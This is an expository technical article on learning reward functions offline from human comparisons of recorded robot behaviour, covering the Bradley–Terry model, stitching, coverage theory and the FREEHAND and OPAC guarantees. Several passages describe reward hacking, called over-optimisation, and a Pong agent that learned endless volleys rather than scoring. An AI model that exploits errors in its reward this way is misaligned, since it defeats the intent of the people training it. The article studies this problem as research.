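# Learning Reward Functions from Human Preferences over Recorded Behaviour

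## Learning a reward from recorded behaviour and human comparisons

Offline preference-based reward learning is a set of machine-learning methods for training an agent that cannot practise. The agent, typically a real or simulated robot, has only a fixed archive of recorded behaviour, which may have served a different purpose originally. People watch pairs of short clips from the archive and mark the one they prefer. One algorithm uses their choices to fit a reward function, which assigns a number to each moment of behaviour. Another algorithm then uses the same archive to learn how to act to collect as much of that reward as possible.

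The methods address two practical difficulties. First, people often cannot write down what they want from a machine, but they can convey it through comparisons if they recognise it when they see it. For example, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, note that it is unclear how to express a well-scrambled egg as a function of a robot's sensors. Second, collecting new experience by trial and error can be expensive, as in robotics and healthcare, or dangerous, as in driving (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*). Learning from recordings removes the need for new trials.

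### The point robot

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) gives a small example of the problem. A point robot, in effect a simulated ball, moves through an open maze under forces along two axes. In the recordings, it travels between random start and goal positions on a grid of five by three points. The person wants the robot to circle the maze counter-clockwise indefinitely, but no recorded clip contains a complete orbit. One of the three authors compared pairs of clips and picked the better one in each, and the method used those choices and the recordings to produce a policy that circles the maze. The paper shows the result as plotted paths, without a score, and the labeller knew the method well. The example therefore shows that the method can work but gives little evidence of how reliable it is.

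The standard vocabulary fits the robot easily. At each step the robot is in a state $s$, which consists of four numbers, two for its position and two for its velocity. It takes an action $a$, a force along each axis, and moves to a next state. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward $r(s,a)$ is a number for one step, and the return is the sum of the rewards along a stretch of behaviour. A trajectory is one complete recorded run of states and actions; a segment is a short consecutive piece of a trajectory, often about 50 steps long. The aim is a policy with the highest expected discounted return,

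$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In ordinary reinforcement learning the environment supplies $r$. In the problem that Shin and colleagues define, the true reward exists only in the person's judgement. The offline dataset holds states, actions and next states with no rewards attached, and the learner can add nothing to it.

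The behaviour policy is the rule that chose the actions in the recordings, and the learner does not know what it was. Shin and colleagues allow it to be almost anything, including random motion, a mixture of several policies, or demonstrations of several tasks. The point robot's maze and recordings come from *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a public collection of datasets for testing offline methods. Its description of the maze data shows why trying to identify the behaviour policy can be hopeless. A planner picks a random goal and lays a chain of waypoints towards it, and a controller steers the robot from one waypoint to the next. Because the controller keeps track of the waypoints it has reached, it may apply different forces at the same position and velocity, so a rule that looks only at the current state cannot reproduce it. Fu and colleagues warn that such data biases methods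 that rely on the probabilities of the recorded actions, and recordings of people cause the same problem.

### From comparisons to a reward

A query is a pair of segments put to a labeller, and the answer is a preference label. To get from labels to rewards, one needs an assumption about how people choose. Most of this literature adopts the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any sort. Write $\hat r$ for the reward function to be fitted, usually a neural network, and $\hat R(\sigma) = \sum_t \hat r(s_t, a_t)$ for the return it gives to a segment $\sigma$. The model sets the probability that a person prefers $\sigma^1$ to $\sigma^2$ at

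$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2))}}.$$

If the two segments have returns of 3 and 1, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.88. Equal returns give 0.5. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

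Fitting the reward model means choosing $\hat r$ so that the predicted probabilities match the labels. The usual measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss,

$$L(\hat r) = -\sum \left[\mu \log \hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + (1-\mu)\log \hat P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\right],$$

in which the sum runs over all labelled pairs and $\mu$ is 1 if the person chose $\sigma^1$, 0 if the person chose $\sigma^2$, and one half for a tie. In the worked case, a person who picks the segment with return 3 adds about 0.13 to the loss. A person who picks the other one adds about 2.13. The slopes differ too. The expected answer pushes the two returns apart with a weight of 0.12, whereas the unexpected answer pulls them together with a weight of 0.88, so a surprising label moves the model about seven times as hard.

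The formula depends only on the difference in return between the two segments. If the segments are equally long, adding 10 points to every step of both leaves the predicted preference unchanged. The labels therefore do not determine the zero point of the reward, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before using them. The labels do provide information about the scale, which reflects how consistently people choose. Doubling the rewards in the worked case from 3 and 1 to 6 and 2 raises the probability from 0.88 to 0.98. Each label also constrains only the total reward over a segment, and the network learns how to divide that total among some 50 steps by generalising across many segments.

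The model is a crude description of people. It implies that mistakes vanish as the gap between two segments grows, but a tired labeller can press the wrong key even on an easy pair. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10 per cent chance that the answer is random, which lowers the 0.88 to 0.84 and caps every prediction at 0.95. They also let labellers declare two clips incomparable, and dropped those pairs. The core of the method has hardly changed since. *PrefO2O* (2026), a recent method for transferring preferences between tasks, uses segments of states and actions, a label with a third value for indifference, the Bradley–Terry probability and the cross-entropy loss.

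### The standard pipeline

Shin and colleagues set out the procedure that most later offline work follows or modifies. A program cuts the recorded trajectories into segments and forms a large pool of pairs. It selects a pair, either at random or by estimating which pair's answer would most reduce uncertainty about the reward, and shows the two clips to the labeller. It then refits the reward model to all the answers so far and selects the next pair. When the query budget runs out, the reward model relabels the dataset by computing a reward for every step, including the great majority that nobody has looked at. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on this fixed dataset, without acting in the environment, and treats the computed rewards as if they had been recorded with the original data.

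In one maze, Shin and colleagues started with 5 random pairs, added 10 queries one at a time, and used the resulting reward model to relabel a million recorded steps. With segments of 50 steps, 15 queries would cover at most 1,500 of those steps. This ratio is favourable because the task was simple and the labeller was a script that used the maze's true reward. Even so, the pipeline relies heavily on the reward model's guesses about behaviour that no one has judged. Wrong guesses enter the dataset as rewards, and the policy learner cannot distinguish them from correct ones.

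A policy may then exploit such errors, so that the learned return rises while the true return falls. This is called over-optimisation. In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) identify it as one of two main reasons why offline preference methods learn so little from each label, along with inefficient exploration. The two-stage design has nonetheless remained the norm. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) describe it as typical of existing methods and propose learning a general representation of the recordings before using the preferences.

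### Stitching

Offline reinforcement learning can teach a policy to orbit from an archive without orbits, because it can join pieces of different recordings into behaviour that none of them shows. Fu and colleagues call this stitching. If one trajectory runs from A to B and another from B to C, a learner can combine them into a route from A to C. Imitation would fail at this task. Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to learn from recordings, trains a policy to predict the recorded action in each state, so the point robot would make more trips between random points.

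The mechanism is the value function, an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then continues by its policy. It is defined recursively, with the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next action. Suppose that arriving at C gives a reward of 1, nothing else gives any reward, each leg takes one step and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The recording from B to C gives the action "go to C" a value of 1. The recording from A to B contains no reward, but it ends at B, where the other recording starts, so "go to B" receives a value of 0.9 through this shared state.

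Orbiting suits this method because its reward can be local, depending only on the agent's current position and velocity. A counter-clockwise circuit consists of moving up the right side of the maze, left across the top, down the left side and right along the bottom. Random trips contain many stretches of each movement. If a person prefers clips of these movements, the reward model learns to favour the corresponding combinations of position and velocity, and a policy that follows them from place to place circles the maze. A reward for reaching a destination could not specify this behaviour, because an orbit has no destination.

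Shin and colleagues measured a similar result on a cart that carries a hinged pole. Their archive held 1,000 runs of 200 steps under random control, in which the pole stood balanced, with the cart in view, for 23 steps on average. The policy trained from preferences for balancing kept it there for 111. When the preference was for the pole to spin counter-clockwise, the number of steps spent doing so rose from 72 to 190. Random control had produced fragments of each behaviour, and the learner extended them well beyond what was typical of the archive. If no recording went up the right side of the maze, however, more labels would not supply the missing piece. The results therefore depend heavily on coverage, meaning how well the dataset represents what the desired policy would do.

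### What an agent loses when it cannot act

The method of Christiano and colleagues works online, with the agent acting in its environment throughout training. Three processes run at the same time. The policy acts and improves against the current reward model; the program sends pairs of segments from this new behaviour to a person for comparison; and the program refits the reward model to all the answers so far, which changes the reward the policy is trained to maximise. Clips last one to two seconds, and labellers needed three to five seconds for a typical query. With 900 queries and less than an hour of human time, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips. This required no recording of a backflip, because a person chose the more promising of two clips of the robot's own attempts, and the next clips came from a policy slightly closer to a backflip.

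An offline learner can keep asking labellers for comparisons, but only of recorded behaviour. The final policy may do things that no labeller has compared, and further queries cannot include them. The learner also cannot choose what the archive contains. An online agent that is unsure about part of a maze can go there, while an offline one depends on where an unknown behaviour policy went. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the wider field, identifies counterfactuals as the basic difficulty, because the data do not show what an untried action would have led to and the learner cannot try it to find out.

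Errors in the reward also go uncorrected. When an online policy exploits a flaw in the reward model, the exploit appears in the next batch of clips and the labeller ranks those clips lower. Christiano and colleagues tested training without this check by collecting all the labels at the start. On the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up endless identical volleys. They concluded that people generally have to give feedback during training rather than before it.

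That conclusion applies only indirectly to the offline problem. The Pong agent still acted freely in the game, so its behaviour could move far from what the labels described, which was the play of a barely trained agent at the start of training. An offline archive may be far more varied, and offline algorithms commonly keep the policy close to the recorded actions. The experiment, which used scripted labels and three runs per game, shows a real danger but does not establish how often it arises when the policy has to stay near its data.

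Offline methods also have advantages. *SPLC* (2026), a study of robots that move through crowds, attributes the interest in these methods to the cost of keeping people available for questions throughout training. Shin and colleagues stress safety, because a new query normally requires the robot to perform both behaviours, physically or in a faithful simulator, whereas archived clips only need to be replayed.

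### How the problem took shape

Researchers studied learning from preferences over behaviour before they applied deep learning to it. Riad Akrour and colleagues published a method called preference-based policy learning in 2011, and several related proposals followed. According to Christiano and colleagues, the closest forerunners of their 2017 method dealt with small discrete problems or continuous ones with four degrees of freedom, assumed a reward that was linear in hand-coded features, and asked people to compare whole trajectories. Their method used neural networks instead of hand-coded features and short clips instead of whole trajectories. The same combination of comparisons, reward model and reinforcement learning later became a standard way to train chatbots.

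*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) presents T-REX, a method that learns a reward offline from a fixed set of trajectories ranked from worst to best. T-REX draws pairs of partial trajectories, 50 steps long in the robot tasks, and gives each one the rank of the trajectory it came from. A handful of ranked trajectories therefore yields thousands of labels, some of them wrong. Fitting the reward needs no access to the environment, but the policy then learned by ordinary trial and error in a simulator. On many tasks, the final policy did more than twice as well as the best trajectory in the ranked set. In the robot experiments, however, the ranking came from the true reward.

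The other half came from the offline reinforcement learning methods that Levine and colleagues surveyed in 2020 and the D4RL datasets. Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021) combined the two in a workshop paper, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, which already used the orbiting robot as its main example. The 2023 paper covered the problem more fully, with more datasets and a pilot study of six people. In it, they acknowledge that none of the components is new by itself, but claim that the combination is new in being able to learn tasks that the archive never shows. In 2021 they had reported that ten rounds of queries were enough for a simulated running robot to match a policy trained on the true reward, but in 2023 they wrote that ten rounds were not enough.

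## What theory says the recorded data must contain

Stitching can only combine behaviour that was recorded, so any guarantee for an offline method depends on an assumption about what the recordings cover. Theorists usually express this coverage as a ratio between how often the desired policy would do something and how often the recordings show it. The ratio can refer to single steps or to complete trajectories, but covering complete trajectories can require impossible amounts of data for long tasks. A proof published in 2023 appeared to show that learning from preferences needs coverage of complete trajectories. Later work identified conditions under which covering single steps is enough.

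### Coverage of steps and of trajectories

Let $\mu$ be the behaviour policy and $H$ the number of steps in a trajectory. For any policy $\pi$, let $d_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the probability that it is in state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$ there, and let $d^{\pi}(\tau)$ be the probability that it produces the complete trajectory $\tau$. Two concentrability coefficients measure how badly the recordings cover $\pi$:

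$$C_{\text{step}}(\pi) = \max_{h}\,\sup_{s,a}\frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\mu}(s,a)}, \qquad C_{\text{traj}}(\pi) = \sup_{\tau}\frac{d^{\pi}(\tau)}{d^{\mu}(\tau)}.$$

Each coefficient measures the worst case. A step-level coefficient of 100 means that some state-action pair is 100 times rarer in the recordings than under the policy. If the recordings never contain that pair, the coefficient is infinite.

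A chain of ten positions shows how much the two ratios can differ. At each position the robot chooses between a good action, which earns a point, and a bad one, which doesn't. Either action moves it to the next position. The behaviour policy chooses by flipping a fair coin each time. The best policy takes the good action with probability 1 and the behaviour policy takes it with probability 1/2, so the step-level ratio is 2. A run of ten good actions has probability 1 under the best policy and $1/2^{10}$ under the behaviour policy, so the trajectory-level ratio is 1,024. In an archive of 1,000 runs, the good action at each position appears about 500 times, yet there is a 38 per cent chance that no run contains all ten. With 50 positions the step-level ratio is still 2, but the trajectory-level ratio is about $10^{15}$.

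If the recordings included a reward for every step, the smaller ratio would usually be the relevant one, because the learner could estimate the worth of each action separately. But a preference label depends on the total reward over a whole trajectory, so the larger ratio might govern preference learning.

### Planning against the worst plausible reward

According to *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023), the only earlier guarantee for the offline problem came from Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao, also in 2023. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features of a trajectory, so learning the reward means estimating the weights. Their method builds an ellipsoid of plausible weights around the best estimate and selects a policy that does well even under the least favourable weights in it.

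Zhan and colleagues extend the idea to general classes of reward functions, including neural networks, and allow the reward to depend on the whole trajectory in any way at all. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, begins with maximum likelihood: it finds the reward in the class that makes the observed labels most probable, which amounts to minimising the cross-entropy loss. It then forms a confidence set $\mathcal{R}$ of all rewards whose log-likelihood comes within a chosen margin of the best. These are the rewards that the labels have not ruled out. Finally it plans against the worst of them:

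$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\Big( J(\pi; r) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(\tau)] \Big).$$

Here $J(\pi;r)$ is the expected return of $\pi$ under the reward $r$, and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference distribution over trajectories.

The subtraction is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences between returns. Suppose that two rewards fit the labels equally well. Under the first, the recorded trajectories earn 10 on average, a cautious policy earns 11 and a bold policy earns 8. Under the second, the figures are 2, 3 and 6. The labels cannot determine whether the recorded average should be 10 or 2. Without the subtraction, the bold policy has the better worst case, 6 against 3, only because the second reward is lower overall. Measured against the recorded average, the cautious policy gains 1 under either reward, whereas the bold policy loses 2 under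 the first and gains 4 under the second, so the planner chooses the cautious policy. Zhan and colleagues recommend using the recorded trajectories as the reference. The learner can estimate their average reward directly from the data, and this adds a small error that shrinks as the dataset grows.

FREEHAND is an application of pessimism, the principle of valuing a policy by a low estimate wherever the data leave its value uncertain. A short argument shows what pessimism achieves. Write $V_r(\pi)$ for the expression in brackets above and $r^*$ for the true reward. If $r^*$ is in the confidence set, the worst-case value of any policy is at most its true value. FREEHAND's policy has the highest worst-case value of all, so for any target policy $\pi_{\text{tar}}$,

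$$V_{r^*}(\pi_{\text{tar}}) - V_{r^*}(\hat\pi) \;\le\; V_{r^*}(\pi_{\text{tar}}) - \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}} V_r(\pi_{\text{tar}}).$$

The target policy is the only policy on the right-hand side of the bound. The learner's loss is therefore no greater than the uncertainty that remains about the target after labelling, even if the labels provide little information about other policies.

The standard pipeline has no such protection if it relabels the archive with a single best-fitting reward. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, analyse this procedure for recordings that carry one total score per trajectory. Their bound requires the archive to cover every policy the learner might return, whichever offline algorithm is used, because the reward is fixed before anyone knows which policy will exploit its errors. This is a theoretical counterpart of over-optimisation.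 A pessimistic version, which fits a separate reward for each candidate policy, requires coverage of only the best policy.

### FREEHAND's guarantee

FREEHAND's own measure of coverage depends on the class of rewards under consideration. Take a candidate reward $r$ and its error about the difference in return between two trajectories. Let $b_r$ be the average of this error when the first trajectory comes from the target policy and the second from the reference. Let $e_r$ be the root mean square of the same error over pairs like the recorded ones, whose two members come from distributions $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$. The coefficient is the largest ratio of the two over the whole class, or zero if every ratio is negative:

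$$C_r = \max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r}\frac{b_r}{e_r}\right\}.$$

The labels keep $e_r$ small for every reward in the confidence set, but they do not test $b_r$ directly. If the coefficient is large, a reward can look accurate on the recordings and still be badly wrong about the target.

When the reference is $\mu_1$, the coefficient is at most $\sqrt{C_{\text{traj}}}$. It reaches that value if the class contains every function of a trajectory, but it can be far smaller. In the ten-step chain, if the candidates are sums of step rewards and both members of each pair come from the coin-flipping policy, $C_r^2$ is 5, whereas $C_{\text{traj}}$ is 1,024. The gap arises because the learner needs to estimate only ten differences, one for each position, and every recorded run provides information about all of them.

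With $N$ labelled pairs, Zhan and colleagues prove that with high probability FREEHAND's policy falls short of the target by at most a constant times

$$C_r\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The quantity $\mathcal{N}$ measures the size of the reward class, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many comparisons. The factor $\kappa$ is the reciprocal of the smallest slope of the logistic curve over all differences in return that can occur. It is about 150 if returns span 5 points and about 22,000 if they span 10. Since the required number of comparisons grows with $\kappa^2$, doubling the range from 5 to 10 multiplies it by roughly 21,000. At a gap of 10 almost every answer goes the same way, so the labels provide little information for distinguishing a gap of 10 from a gap of 8. This is a worst case, and an archive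 with many closely matched pairs may be much more informative.

The guarantee also requires that the true reward belong to the class and that people choose according to the assumed model. The basic version assumes the environment's dynamics are known. An extension estimates them from the recordings and plans against the worst plausible dynamics as well, which adds another error term with its own coverage coefficient. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the planning step is computationally hard in general and suggest replacing the confidence set with a penalty on rewards that fit the labels poorly.

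### An archive that teaches nothing

To show that step-level coverage can be insufficient, Zhan and colleagues construct an archive that contains only two different runs, with two possible actions, A and B. The first run uses B only at the second-last step, and the other uses B only at the last step. Both use A at every other step. In the simplest case, each run makes up half of the archive.

Consider two possible rewards, one that gives a point for each A in the last two steps and another that gives a point for each B there. Both runs have a return of exactly 1 under either reward, so each run is equally likely to be preferred, and no number of labels can distinguish the two rewards. The best ending is AA under the first reward and BB under the second. Any policy's expected returns under the two rewards add up to 2, but the best possible return under each reward is 2. The learner's policy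 must therefore fall at least 1 point short of the best return under at least one of the rewards.

The step-level ratio in this archive is only 2, as in the chain, because A and B each appear half the time at both critical steps. But the trajectory-level ratio is infinite, since no recorded run ends in AA or BB. Zhan and colleagues conclude that per-step coverage does not suffice for efficient learning even when, as here, a run's reward is simply the sum of its step rewards.

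A companion result shows that a loss of order $\sqrt{(C-1)/N}$ is unavoidable when the trajectory-level ratio can be as large as $C$ and $N$ is large. FREEHAND nearly matches this dependence. The result is limited evidence about long tasks, because it also holds for single-step tasks, where the two ratios are identical. The two-run archive is the main obstacle to replacing the trajectory-level ratio with the step-level one.

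### Fitting rewards and values together

A result published three years later seems to contradict this. Ren and Xie's *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) presents an algorithm whose guarantee depends on the step-level ratio of the best policy alone. The algorithm, OPAC (outcome-based pessimistic actor-critic), learns from recordings with one numerical score per trajectory, which may be noisy but equals the true return on average. OPAC alternates between evaluating its current policy and improving it.

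To evaluate a policy $\pi$, OPAC searches for a step-by-step reward $r$ and a value function $f$ that together minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,f) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{BE}}(\pi,r,f) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{RM}}(r).$$

The term $\mathcal{L}(\pi,f)$ measures how much higher $f$ rates the policy's own actions than the recorded ones, and minimising it makes the estimate of the policy as pessimistic as possible. The term $\mathcal{L}^{\text{BE}}$ penalises values that differ from the immediate reward plus the value of what follows. The term $\mathcal{L}^{\text{RM}}$ penalises rewards whose sums along the recorded trajectories differ from the scores. The weight $\beta$ determines how strongly the data limit this pessimism. OPAC then makes actions with high values more probable and repeats the evaluation. Its final output is a mixture that picks one of the policies from all the rounds at random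 at the start of each run and follows it to the end.

Unlike the relabelling pipeline, OPAC selects the reward again every time the policy changes. A policy cannot benefit for long from an error in one fitted reward, because the next evaluation can select another reward that fits the scores about as well and gives that policy a lower value.

With $n$ trajectories and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, Ren and Xie prove a loss of order

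$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{step}}(\pi^*)}{n}},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. This requires enough rounds of improvement, a suitable $\beta$, and function classes that contain the true reward and can represent the values the algorithm computes. Equivalently, about $H^4 C_{\text{step}}/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories suffice for a loss of at most $\varepsilon$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a loss of a tenth of the maximum return at a ratio of 2 takes 20,000 trajectories for 10 steps and 500,000 for 50. The first figure is no bargain, as the ten-step chain has only 1,024 different runs. The second is tiny beside the $10^{15}$ runs of the 50-step chain.

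They also prove that no algorithm using such scores can do better by more than constant and logarithmic factors. The hard case is a chain with two actions, deterministic movement and a step-level ratio of at most 2. The fourth power follows from a rough calculation. Suppose the better action at each position is worth $\delta$ more than the other, so that choosing wrongly throughout lowers the return by $H\delta$. If the noise in a score is as wide as the range of returns, $H$, it takes about $(H/\delta)^2$ trajectories to detect a difference of $\delta$. Setting $H\delta$ equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $H^4/\varepsilon^2$.

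For recordings with a reward at every step, Ren and Xie cite a lower bound of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ from 2021. They interpret the difference, a factor of 50 for a 50-step task, as the effect of compressing $H$ rewards into one score. This difference depends on the scores being noisy, however. If every score were the exact return, eleven suitably varied runs would determine all the unknowns in the ten-step chain, which are one baseline and ten differences.

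For preferences, Ren and Xie replace the squared error on the scores with the cross-entropy loss and keep the rest of the algorithm. The leading term is again $H^2\sqrt{C_{\text{step}}/n}$, multiplied by constants that depend on the Bradley–Terry model. The matching lower bound covers only numerical scores, so exactly how much data is needed to learn from comparisons remains an open question. The constants may also be large. Jia and colleagues derive a preference bound that grows exponentially with the range of returns, and they regard this growth as a basic property of the Bradley–Terry model. If each step can earn a point and the model's scale stays fixed, longer trajectories have a wider range of returns, so the constants can also grow with $H$ and the favourable $H^2$ factor can understate the effect of trajectory length.

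### Why the 2023 and 2026 results agree

The two analyses make different assumptions about rewards and about where the recordings come from.

| | Zhan and colleagues | Ren and Xie |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | Any function of the whole trajectory | Sum of step rewards, for the results above |
| Recordings | Any distributions over trajectories | Independent runs of one policy that looks only at the current state and step |
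| Dynamics | Known, or estimated in an extension | Unknown |
| Coverage in the guarantee | $C_r$, which is at most $\sqrt{C_{\text{traj}}}$ | $C_{\text{step}}$ of the best policy |

Learning fails on the two-run archive but succeeds in Ren and Xie's setting because of where the recordings come from. FREEHAND also allows much more complicated rewards, but the archive's rewards are additive, so additivity alone cannot explain the difference. No single policy of the kind Ren and Xie assume could generate that archive. A policy that chose A and B equally often at each of the last two steps, regardless of its earlier choice, would also end a quarter of its runs with AA and a quarter with BB. One of the two rewards gives these runs returns of 2 and 0, and the other gives 0 and 2. In the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer AA with probability 0.88 in one case and 0.12 in the other, and a few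 dozen such comparisons would normally be enough to tell the two rewards apart.

The general argument comes from Jia and colleagues, who studied whether training needs feedback on every step of a task or only on its outcome. Let $f(s,a)$ be the error of the learned reward at one step. Fitting the labels makes the total error small on recorded trajectories, but an error of +5 in the first half of a trajectory could cancel an error of −5 in the second. A new policy might then combine that first half with the second half of another trajectory, where the error is also +5, for a total error of 10.

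Errors cannot cancel in this way on a large scale if all the recordings come from a single policy whose actions depend only on the current state. Among runs that pass through a given state, what happens afterwards depends only on that state, so the errors in the early and late parts are statistically independent and their variances add. If the total error is always close to zero, neither part's error can vary much, so every run through that state must have nearly the same early error, say $c$, and a late error near $-c$. Joining the early part of one run to the late part of another therefore keeps the total close to zero. States where this fails must be rare in the recordings, and the target policy visits them at most $C_{\text{step}}$ times as often as the recording policy does. Errors therefore do not build up when the learner stitches runs together, because of the same independence that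 makes stitching possible.

Jia and colleagues show that moving from the recordings to the target policy multiplies the mean squared error of the total by at most about $H^3 C_{\text{step}}$. A sharper inequality for the average error, which Ren and Xie use, comes from Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, a paper about training language models to reason:

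$$\frac{\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\sum_h f(s_h,a_h)\big]\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\big(\sum_h f(s_h,a_h)\big)^2\big]} \;\le\; 1 + \sum_{h=1}^{H}\chi^2\!\left(d_h^{\pi}\,\|\,d_h^{\mu}\right) \;\le\; H\,C_{\text{step}}(\pi).$$

The $\chi^2$-divergence measures how much the target's distribution at step $h$ differs from the recorded one. In the ten-step chain it equals 1 at every step, so the middle expression is 11, whereas an argument based on whole trajectories would give 1,024. The learned reward can still be wrong at individual steps. If it is one point too high for everything at step 3 and one point too low for everything at step 4, the errors cancel and every policy's return is still correct.

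If rewards are additive and both members of each pair come from one policy that looks only at the current state, the inequality also implies that $C_r^2$ is at most $H C_{\text{step}}/2$, so FREEHAND, too, needs only step-level coverage. For the two-run archive, $C_r$ is infinite, as expected. The apparent conflict therefore comes mainly from the kind of archive rather than the choice of algorithm.

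Real archives often resemble the two-run case. Pooling the work of two operators with different fixed habits produces that pattern, and the maze recordings in D4RL come from a controller that remembers its waypoints. The inequality can still hold for a pooled archive. If a share $p$ of the runs comes from one suitable policy with ratio $C$, the mean squared error over the whole archive is at least $p$ times the error over those runs, so the inequality holds with $C/p$ in place of $C$. Having only a tenth of the archive come from such a policy would therefore multiply the constant by ten. An archive made up entirely of rigid habits may have no usable share.

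### When every step has to succeed

Additive rewards are still essential to Ren and Xie's positive result. They also consider tasks in which a trajectory counts only if every step succeeds, so that its value is the product of $H$ step rewards, each 0 or 1. For such tasks, they prove that any offline learner may have an expected loss of at least

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(1 - n\,2^{1-H}\right)$$

out of a best possible value of 1, even though movement is deterministic and the step-level ratio is at most 2. Getting the loss below 1/8 takes on the order of $2^H$ trajectories. The formula gives 256 for ten steps and about $3\times10^{14}$ for 50.

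Suppose that in the chain, one of two actions is correct at each position, and a run succeeds only if all ten choices are correct. A policy that chooses at random succeeds on average once in 1,024 runs. A failed run shows only that at least one choice was wrong. If the recordings marked each step as right or wrong, a single run would reveal the whole solution. Comparing failed runs cannot supply this information, because they are all equally worthless.

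Ren and Xie describe ways of combining step rewards, intermediate between sums and products, that keep the amount of data needed polynomial in $H$. Differences between step rewards must be recoverable from the combined outcome and preserved by the recursion that computes values. The analysis assumes the combination rule is known, but with human labellers it usually is not. Someone comparing two clips may add up the merits of each, or may reject one outright because the robot fell at the end.

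### What an unknown behaviour policy rules out

Neither FREEHAND nor OPAC uses the probabilities of the recorded actions, so both can in principle run on an archive of unknown origin. However, the user then cannot tell whether the methods' guarantees are meaningful for that archive.

Coverage is a ratio whose numerator and denominator are both unknown. The denominator is the distribution of the recordings. In a small discrete problem, one could estimate it by counting, but a robot with continuous positions and velocities practically never visits the same state twice. The numerator depends on the best policy, which the learner is still trying to find. The theorems guarantee a small loss if the ratio is small, but they cannot be used to check whether it is small for a given dataset.

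Importance weighting becomes unreliable for a similar reason. It evaluates a new policy on old data by multiplying each recorded return by the product of $\pi(a\mid s)/\mu(a\mid s)$ over all steps. The results can be very noisy even when the behaviour policy $\mu$ is known. In the ten-step chain, the one faultless run in 1,024 carries all the weight. If $\mu$ is unknown, the learner has to estimate it, and small errors multiply across steps. A 10 per cent error at each of 50 steps, always in the same direction, distorts a weight by a factor of 117. A pooled archive may have no correct single-step policy to estimate. A policy fitted to the two-run archive would give each of the four possible endings a probability of a quarter, although two of them each make up half the archive and the other two never occur.

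The assumption of a single policy that looks only at the current state is partly testable. If earlier actions help to predict the next one from the same state, the assumption is false. Adding the whole past to the state makes any behaviour satisfy the assumption, but the last state of a run then identifies the entire run, so the step-level ratio becomes the trajectory-level one. Jia and colleagues make this point about language models, whose state is the text so far. Adding only the part of the past that the behaviour policy used, such as the current waypoint in the maze, would increase the ratio much less, but the archive may not contain it.

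One part of FREEHAND's guarantee requires no knowledge of coverage. If the recordings serve as both reference and target, $C_r$ is zero, and with high probability the learned policy is at least as good as the average recorded behaviour, apart from the error in estimating that average. The assumptions about the reward class, the labellers and the dynamics must still hold. This guarantee is useful protection against harm, but it is modest for a method whose appeal is that it can produce behaviour absent from the recordings.

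### Whole trajectories and short segments

The guarantees for preferences apply to comparisons of complete trajectories, but labellers usually compare short segments. One could apply the theorems to segments by treating each as a short trajectory that begins in a recorded state. With 50-step segments, the guarantee would then cover return over the next 50 steps from such states. A 1,000-step task contains 20 stretches of that length, and errors can accumulate across them. The policy may also begin most of these stretches in states that are rare in the recorded data.

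Short segments have compensating benefits. Their returns cover a narrower range, so the logistic curve is less flat and $\kappa$ is smaller. Errors also have fewer ways to cancel within a segment. At the extreme, Zhan and colleagues analyse comparisons between two actions in the same state, where coverage of states and actions replaces coverage of trajectories. However, they assume that people judge each action by the return that would follow if the agent acted optimally afterwards, so labellers must predict consequences that a clip would have shown them.

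The theorems also assume that query pairs are drawn independently, but in practice segments from one trajectory are related, and many programs select pairs for their expected usefulness. The bounds treat the labelled trajectories as all the available data, but archives typically hold far more recordings than labels, so some analyses count the two separately.

Finally, the theorems assume that the number of steps is fixed in advance. Adding a constant to the reward for every step therefore changes all returns by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged. The labels do not determine this constant, which matters in a task that can end early, because a positive constant favours policies that keep going and a negative one favours policies that stop.

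## Control experiments with constant and wrong rewards

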